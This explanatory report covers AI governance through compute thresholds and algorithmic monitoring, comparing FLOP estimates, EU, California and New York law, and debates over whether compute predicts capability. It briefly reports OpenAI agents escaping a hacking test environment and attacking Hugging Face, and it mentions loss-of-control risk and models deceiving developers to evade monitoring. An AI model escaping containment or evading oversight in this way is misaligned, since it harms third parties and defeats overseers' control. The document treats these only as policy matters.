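# Compute Thresholds and Algorithmic Monitoring as Ways to Track Dangerous AI Development

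## What is the difference between tracking compute and tracking algorithms?

Compute-threshold monitoring and algorithmic monitoring are two ways for a government to follow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) and learn early of a model that could do serious harm. Compute-threshold monitoring tracks the chips, data centres and arithmetic operations that go into a model, and reaching a fixed number of operations triggers a legal duty or closer scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets a threshold of 10^25 operations. Algorithmic monitoring tracks how developers train their models, what data they use and what the resulting models can do. Both approaches mainly target frontier models, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) defines as the most capable general-purpose models.

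A model could help someone with little training make a biological or chemical weapon, or help a skilled team make a worse one. It could also find flaws in software and break into computer systems. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives automated hacking as an example of a capability with both civil and hostile uses. Another risk is loss of control, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. The European Commission lists this among the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. In runaway automated AI R&D, AI systems would do the research that produces their successors, each generation would speed up the next, and capabilities would grow faster than anyone could test them.

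### Compute, algorithms and data

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. How capable the model becomes depends on compute (the arithmetic done in training), algorithms (the design of the model and the training procedure), and data (the material it learns from). A developer who is short of one can often make up for it with another.

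DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a well-documented case of algorithms replacing compute. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, a design called a mixture of experts (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, the company's account of its hardware, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report that training takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that uses all its parameters on every token. The programmer Simon Willison, in *DeepSeek v3*, found that Meta had used 11 times as many chip-hours on nearly the same number of tokens. Zhao and colleagues claim comparable or better performance for designs like theirs. Some of the saving may come from better data rather than better algorithms, and outsiders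 cannot easily separate the two because DeepSeek published very little about its data.

Data can replace compute as well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission with the same title as Heim and Koessler's paper, describes an experiment on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Researchers further trained a small model (1.3 billion parameters) on high-quality synthetic examples, which another model had written. This extra training used about 2% as much compute as the original training and raised the model's score from 45% to 68%. Compute can also replace data. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, learned the board game Go without any human games by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so nearly all of its compute went into generating its own training data.

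One input can substitute for another only up to a point. Small models with specialised training do well on the test in question, but Erben and colleagues note that they appear to lack the flexibility of larger models across different kinds of reasoning. Still, a government that watches only one input can miss progress from the other two, and how long any fixed threshold stays useful depends heavily on the speed of that progress.

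### The stages of a model's life

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest training run, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens. Post-training follows and includes both fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

DeepSeek used 2.664 million chip-hours to pre-train V3, 119,000 to extend the length of text it could handle, and 5,000 for post-training. Post-training took less than 0.2% of the total. But Heim and Koessler cite estimates from 2023 that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Post-training can also take a larger share of compute. Erben and colleagues put it at roughly 20% for R1, DeepSeek's model for step-by-step reasoning.

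Inference means running a trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and a count of ordinary pre-training compute does not include it. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek used it to pass reasoning skills from R1 to V3. Anyone can download and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. V3 is open-weight, so other people can continue its training on machines that DeepSeek never sees.

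### How to count training compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as the addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, while FLOP/s is the number a chip can perform each second. Heim and Koessler illustrate the difference with an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. If it ran at that speed for a week, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

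There are two standard estimates of a model's training compute. The parameter formula starts from the model:

**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Only active parameters count, so the calculation for V3 uses 37 billion parameters, not 671 billion.

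The hardware formula starts from the machines:

**training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation**

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They fall short of their peak mostly because they spend time waiting for data from memory or for results from an earlier step. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60%.

For DeepSeek-V3 the parameter formula gives

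6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek used H800 chips, and the three stages of training add up to about 2.79 million chip-hours. With a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s (989 teraFLOP/s) and an assumed utilisation of 33%, the hardware formula gives

(2.79 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (989 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.33 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The agreement is partly luck, although the peak speed and the chip-hours are both sound. The H800 is a variant of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, and SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* reports that it has the same computing power but a slower network connection. Zhao and colleagues report that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that pace, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or about 2.67 million chip-hours, which fits the published figure for pre-training.

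The 33% utilisation figure is too low. Zhao and colleagues report 385 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or about 39% utilisation, which raises the hardware estimate to 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP for all the chip-hours and 3.7 × 10^24 for pre-training alone. The parameter formula also gives a somewhat low result, 222 billion operations per token compared with DeepSeek's count of 250 billion, because it leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to those before it. Using DeepSeek's count also gives 3.7 × 10^24 for pre-training. The two estimates agreed at 3.3 × 10^24 because both were too low by a similar amount.

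Even the better match is weak evidence, because every input comes from the developer and the two calculations appear not to be independent. DeepSeek's utilisation figure seems to rest on the same count of operations per token. Each chip handled about 1,540 tokens a second, which at 250 billion operations per token is 385 trillion operations a second. An outsider who knew only the chips and the hours would have to guess the utilisation, and the typical range of 20% to 60% gives 2 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

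The choice of peak speed adds some more uncertainty. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which such chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but it reported utilisation relative to the 16-bit peak. Combining the 8-bit peak with the assumed 33% utilisation would give 6.6 × 10^24.

How much this matters depends on how close a model is to a threshold. All of the figures above put DeepSeek-V3 below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That is small compared with the factor of ten between thresholds, but it could affect whether a model just under a threshold counts as crossing it. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*, a legal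 summary, the Commission accepts either method within an error margin of 30%.

The total also leaves out part of the project. DeepSeek's chip-hours exclude earlier research, small trial runs, and the training of R1, from which V3 learned some of its reasoning. Erben and colleagues would exclude failed experiments from any model's count because, they argue, these advance the field as a whole rather than a particular model.

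### What each approach observes

A cloud company can supply most of the inputs to the hardware formula from its own records, without seeing the model or the data. But the parameter formula requires knowing the model's design and the size of its training set, which developers may regard as trade secrets.

Compute-threshold monitoring tracks how many chips a company has, where they are, how long they run and how much arithmetic it took to train a model. These quantities can be counted and compared across companies, but they don't show what the chips are computing. Two runs of 10^24 FLOP look the same by these measures even if one produces a translation system and the other a model that is good at finding software flaws.

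Algorithmic monitoring covers three different things, and it helps to keep them apart because different people can see them.

- **Methods** are the ways of building and training a model, along with the research behind them. V3's mixture of experts, its 8-bit arithmetic and its use of distillation all belong here. Published papers reveal some methods; others exist only in a company's code and in the heads of its staff.
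- **Data** means what the model learned from: the sources, the filtering, and any synthetic examples. A large collection of virology papers or working attack code would matter more to an inspector than the total number of tokens.
- **Results** are what comes out of training. They include capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, and measures of how much of a company's own research AI systems now carry out.

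The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explains the methods at length and presents a broad set of test results, but it says little about the training data beyond the number of tokens and an assurance that they are diverse and of high quality, a gap that Willison pointed out. An inspector with legal powers could ask for more than DeepSeek chose to publish.

### When each approach can observe

Compute becomes visible earliest because chips and data centres take time to buy and build, and a developer has to set aside machines for a large run before it starts. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer knows one to four weeks before pre-training that a model will cross a threshold. The run then usually lasts two to four months. A government notified at the start learns that a large model is coming, but there is not yet a model to test.

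Someone with access to the developer's plans may also be able to see the methods and data before training. Developers can predict a model's results by extrapolating from smaller models, and they can test checkpoints, the copies of the model that they save during training, but they can't fully evaluate the model until it is finished.

| | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
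| **Compute** | Chip purchases, data centres, the planned size of the run | Chips in use, hours, utilisation | Total FLOP, from logs or from the parameter formula |
| **Methods** | Papers, plans, code, small trial runs | Training code and changes to the procedure | Technical reports; the design of an open-weight model |
| **Data** | Purchases, collection, filtering | The mix of data in use, including new synthetic data | Records of what the developer used |
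| **Results** | Forecasts from smaller models | Tests on checkpoints | Full capability evaluations, incidents in use |

Developers often update a model once it is in use, and anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so "after training" is not a fixed point. These changes may add very little to the compute total and still alter what the model can do. Automated AI R&D complicates the timing further. AI systems that do research run on inference compute, which training-compute thresholds mostly leave out, and the first sign of their success could be a better training method that appears before any unusually large training run begins.

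## What do existing laws require once a model crosses a compute threshold?

Developers must assess risks, publish documents and report incidents once a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP under European Union law, or 10^26 FLOP under California and New York law. The EU also requires them to notify its regulator about the model. None of these laws forbids developers from exceeding the threshold or requires them to get permission first.

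### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and adds duties for those with systemic risk. A model counts as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this test.

According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, the count includes all computation used to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The operations used to generate examples with R1 for DeepSeek-V3 would therefore count towards V3's total, but operations used to answer users after release would not.

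A company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market (the "provider") must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. This applies even if the company is headquartered outside the EU. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission added that providers should estimate the model's total training compute before they start the main pre-training run. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore notify the Commission around the time the run begins.

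Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

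The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, and the number of users. DeepSeek-V3, at 3 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, could in principle come under the heavier duties this way. But its developer would have no duty to notify the Commission, which would have to notice the model on its own.

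The Commission can change the threshold by adopting a delegated act, which updates part of a law without a new vote on the whole. The European Parliament and the member states have three months to object. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change.

Under one of two further compute tests in the 2025 guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. Crossing this lower threshold triggers basic duties, such as providing technical documentation and a summary of the training data.

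The other test concerns companies that modify someone else's model. The modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out how much compute the original used, the test is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Almost no one who fine-tunes an open-weight model meets this test. A modification as small as DeepSeek's own post-training of V3 would use less than 1/150 of the compute needed to meet it, regardless of what the model learned to do.

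### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (*California SB 53*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI legislation). If the definition covered only floating-point operations, a developer could do some of its training in integer arithmetic and leave it out of the count.

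Under SB 53, the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition does not mention synthetic data, so it is unclear whether the compute used to generate it counts. SB 53 also treats modified models differently than the EU does. A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A company that lightly fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP therefore appears to fall outside the law, even though the model's total compute exceeds the threshold.

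SB 53 has two levels of duty. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours.

Frontier developers with gross revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates, are classed as large and have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments with each release. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from their internal use of their models.

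California has no equivalent of the EU's notification requirement. Its law covers a developer once it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but doesn't require it to announce the run. The transparency report is due only when the model is released. The state could learn earlier about a model in internal use from the quarterly summaries, but only if the developer is large and only once the model is usable.

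Changing the compute threshold requires new legislation. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The legislature also stated in the law that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

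SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), as Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify*. The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 went further than SB 53 by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended law largely follows California's, with the same thresholds of 10^26 for compute and $500 million for revenue. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect in January 2027.

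### Executive Order 14110

The United States also had federal reporting thresholds for just under fifteen months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if their training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. The lower threshold reflected a concern that a small, specialised model could help someone design a pathogen. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has a separate threshold for such data.

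Companies had to tell the government about training runs under way or planned, how they protected the models' parameters, and how the models performed in safety tests. They also had to report the location and capacity of any computing cluster that was housed in one data centre, had fast internal networking, and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. That is the peak 16-bit speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. At 35% utilisation, a cluster of that size would take about a month to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for models.

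President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI allowed the Secretary of Commerce to revise its compute thresholds. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalised it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### How many models will cross each line

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models companies will have released above different thresholds by the end of 2028.

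| Threshold | April 2025 count | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Their method first projects the world's total AI compute and then divides it among models. Estimates of the total's annual growth were 3.4-fold from one source and 6.3-fold from the historical record. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, a choice they acknowledge is subjective, which yields about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40% of the total goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

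To divide this compute among models of different sizes, they used 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. They found a steady pattern in which models ten times as large received about ten times as much compute in total. This means that each tenfold band of size contains roughly the same number of models. The forecast puts about 15 models a year in the top band, within a factor of ten of the largest run. A rough rule follows:

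**new models above a line each year ≈ 15 × log10(largest run ÷ threshold)**

If the largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP, about 30 new models a year exceed 10^25 FLOP and about 15 exceed 10^26. If the largest run grows to 10^28, those numbers rise to about 45 and 30. This simplification leaves out most of the uncertainty in the full model, but it shows why the number of models crossing each threshold every year keeps growing.

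The April 2025 count dates from the same month as the forecast, so it can't test the forecast. The size of the largest training runs allows a partial check. The largest 2024 model in the data was OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Two years of 4.1-fold annual growth would bring that to about 6 × 10^26. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about 10^27, a little above the projection. This is weak support for the forecast, because the figure comes from one side of a political argument and companies seldom publish their compute totals.

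The number of models in the database also differs from the number a law covers. The database includes only notable models, so it misses many smaller ones. But some of its models are never released in the EU or the US, and the AI Act may not apply to those that only make images or video.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. It would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year at the median, which suits a regulator with a fixed staff. But a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would be covered, since that would depend on the size of its rivals' runs. A dangerous model would also drop out of scope once the frontier moved on, even though it would be no less dangerous.

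### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a federal law that uses the lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover only developers whose models require more than that much training compute and who have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. These developers would have to test for four kinds of risk (biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI R&D), publish a risk report every six months, and engage an independent evaluator. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

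Anthropic then gave some members of Congress a draft bill, which became public in October. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected the next day. In a post carried by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes, he returned to the point on 30 November, arguing that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models, so rules meant for the most advanced systems would also burden smaller developers, who are less able to absorb the cost.

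Sacks is right that a small company could afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, a run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $14 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Salaries and failed experiments would add to that, but many start-ups raise much more. A law that relied on this threshold alone would cover any start-up that trained such a model.

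Anthropic's framework does not rely on it alone. The table shows how each set of rules applies to four invented cases, assuming every company also sells its model in the EU.

| Developer | Training compute | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, $5 billion AI revenue | 3 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties | None | All duties |
| Start-up, $50 million revenue, $200 million R&D | 3 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties | None | None |
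| The same start-up | 2 × 10^26 | Systemic-risk duties | Basic duties | None |
| New laboratory, no revenue, $2 billion R&D | 2 × 10^26 | Systemic-risk duties | Basic duties | All duties |

The start-up has no duties under Anthropic's framework in either case, even where California's SB 53 would impose basic ones. The framework mainly differs from SB 53 in that it also covers smaller models made by large companies, and laboratories that spend heavily before they earn much. Its text contradicts the claim that the 10^25 line would burden small developers. The EconoTimes account of Sacks's argument does not mention the framework's revenue and spending tests.

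His objection has more force against the draft bill if the bill lacks those tests. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the tests to the June framework and does not say whether the bill repeats them. Two statements from Anthropic suggest that it does, but neither confirms it. A spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, called the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Sacks seems to distinguish between what the company publishes and what it lobbies for. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic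 Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan piece in his favour, quotes him asking whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is unaware of what his own lobbyists have been pushing for.

The word "eventually" in Sacks's post has some basis. The $500 million revenue test rises with inflation but not with the growth of the AI industry, so more companies will exceed it over time, including some whose models are far behind the frontier. The yearly review could raise or lower the figure. But a company with that much AI revenue is no longer small, and Sacks would need to show that testing and reporting cost it enough to matter.

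He also accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Amodei replied to such criticism in August by saying the company tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. The record on company size fits Amodei's account. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, suggested a revenue cut-off of around $100 million, a fifth of the present figure. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, also argues for revenue tests to protect them. The rules could still give Anthropic an advantage over rivals of its own size.

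The argument about cost reflects a disagreement about what the compute threshold is for. Sacks treats it as a marker of the frontier, which implies that it should rise as the largest training runs grow. Anthropic ties it to the compute needed for a potentially dangerous model. It expects that this amount may fall, and suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities if it does. If danger begins at a certain level of capability, better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, and growth in the largest runs is not a reason to raise it.

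### The California review and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Governor Gavin Newsom responded on 18 September by ordering a review of California's AI safety laws. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that he asked for the definition of critical safety incidents to be widened to include losses of control like this one.

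According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the breach escaped SB 53 because the law's definition of a reportable incident is limited to deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has come about. Neither the governor's announcement of the review's results, as published by Random Lengths News, nor the press coverage attributes the gap to the 10^26 compute threshold. OpenAI's leading models are very probably above that threshold if the frontier is near 10^27.

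Three of the statute's four kinds of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the fourth kind covers agents that broke out of a hacking test, since the test was meant to elicit hacking, not deception. A compute threshold of 10^25 would not have settled that question.

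The review's recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, they include wider incident reporting, a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents instead of the current 15 days, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. The panel also wants developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, since SB 53's threshold mostly excludes that compute.

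## How well does training compute indicate what a model can do?

Training compute helps distinguish strong models from weak ones when the models differ greatly in compute, but it is a poor guide when they differ by less than about a factor of ten. Some of the leading models of 2025 and 2026 appear to have been trained with less compute than weaker models. Compute can still work as a first filter, and its main defenders claim no more than that, but a threshold of 10^26 FLOP now misses models that a regulator would want to examine.

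### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine, and tests of those models to decide what their developers must do about the risks. They give several reasons for using compute to make the initial choice.

The most important reason to monitor training compute is that it indicates how capable a model is. Developers who use more compute generally get models that predict text better, and these models tend to do better at other tasks too. A more capable model can do more harm, partly because more people will use it and rely on it.

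Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, so a government can impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the parameters from theft. Duties that depend on test results or the number of users cannot apply until those are known.

Outsiders such as cloud companies can check how much compute a developer used for training, and the figure is hard to manipulate. A developer that cuts its compute without changing its methods gets a weaker model, but it could change its score on a particular benchmark without changing the model much.

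Finally, a compute threshold exempts most developers because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming an optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100. The threshold will exempt fewer developers as compute gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $70 million run would cost $7 million after about seven years.

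Compute is only an indirect indicator of risk. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, prediction correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk. Each of these correlations is imperfect. In the simplest statistical model, three correlations of 0.8 would leave a correlation of only about 0.5 between compute and risk. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

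They conclude that a rough measure should trigger only light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. Heavier restrictions should depend on the test results. A developer might have to take some precautions as soon as it crosses the threshold, but it should be able to drop them if the model turns out to be safe. Other regulators work in a similar way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before doing a full ecological risk assessment, and the EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify the largest online platforms.

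### Scaling laws

The evidence for the first link in the chain comes from scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from the model's size and the amount of training data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a test text.

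One of the laws that Heim and Koessler cite comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022:

**loss ≈ 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28**

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The table applies their formula with that ratio. The last column converts the loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct token.

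| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.92 | 14.7% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.85 | 15.7% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 1.80 | 16.5% |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable loss by about 29%. These figures are a long extrapolation, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to much smaller models, but they show why developers kept building larger ones. The improvement was predictable, so spending more carried fairly little risk.

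The table also shows that a hundred times more compute raises the typical probability by less than two percentage points. The formula doesn't predict whether that gain will let a model write software or plan an experiment. Heim and Koessler note that capability doesn't improve evenly as loss falls. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, although on some of these the trend reversed with still larger models. On others, ability seemed to jump. Some of these jumps may come from how researchers score the tests. If they give no partial credit, a model that gets steadily closer to the correct answer scores zero until it gets the answer exactly right.

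A scaling law also describes one way of training on one kind of data. Better methods or cleaner data change the numbers in the formula, so a model can reach the same loss with less compute.

### Hooker's critique

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed compute threshold to work. Much of her evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models on a shared set of tests. Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, easily beats Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B easily beats BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. Over the two years she examined, more and more large models scored below the best model with fewer than 13 billion parameters. She attributes this to better data and training techniques.

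Hooker compares models by parameters, but the laws set thresholds in compute. Their developers report that Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion. The parameter formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama, so Falcon had over 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. The result still supports Hooker, because Llama outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the compute, and Meta released it only seven months after Falcon. But both models were below every threshold for heavier duties, and neither was the most capable model of its time.

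Hooker also argues that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Researchers can forecast loss quite well, but they have a poor record of forecasting performance on particular tasks. If she is right, no one can know whether a threshold is set at the right level, and she points out that neither the EU nor the US government justified the number it chose.

OpenAI has since published evidence that supports her on this. In late 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released its models' loss on a fixed set of the company's own code that they had not seen in training. (These figures are not comparable with those in the table above, which are for ordinary text.) According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 could converse fluently at a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning well at about 0.91. Below 0.8,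 OpenAI saw what it calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Lower loss did bring new capabilities, as Heim and Koessler would expect, but Pachocki said it was not obvious beforehand that these ones would appear at these levels. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but he doesn't know what they will be.

Hooker's essay also argues that existing thresholds do nothing about toxic text or leaks of memorised private data. Larger models tend to produce more of both, but both problems already appear in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler agree that such harms need other rules. Hooker also complains that laws do not specify precisely enough what to count, which the Commission's 2025 guidelines partly address for the EU. She recommends a threshold that moves each year with the distribution of new models, rather than a fixed number,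 and an index that combines several measures.

### The reply, and how it has held up

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion piece, accepts that small models sometimes beat larger ones. It argues that a filter only has to catch the most capable models, where new dangers will probably appear first, and that frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Testing every new model for dangerous capabilities instead would mean thousands of evaluations, mostly of models that obviously pose no such danger, and many start-ups could not afford them.

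This is a good answer to the Falcon example, because a regulator looking for the first model that can help build a biological weapon doesn't need to know whether Falcon or Llama is better at school mathematics. But the answer holds only if the most capable models are also the ones trained with the most compute, which has become doubtful.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025. GPT-5 followed in August and was more capable, but the research group Epoch AI concluded that it had probably used less training compute. Epoch AI had to estimate this because OpenAI did not publish a total for either model.

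Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has published a comparison that points the same way. He set the pre-training loss of several models beside their scores on an index that Anthropic uses internally to summarise capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
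| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had much better pre-training than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, while the reasoning model o3 had almost the same pre-training loss as GPT-4o and scored 22 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical pre-training losses, and their scores rose by a smaller amount, from 130 to 133 and then 140.

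These loss figures do not show how much compute each model used, because a better method can reach the same loss with less compute. They do show that most of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came after pre-training. Heim and Koessler had expected post-training to bring only incremental improvements, and thought it unlikely to let a model skip generations of compute. o3 overtook a model with clearly stronger pre-training, though the table doesn't show that o3 skipped several generations.

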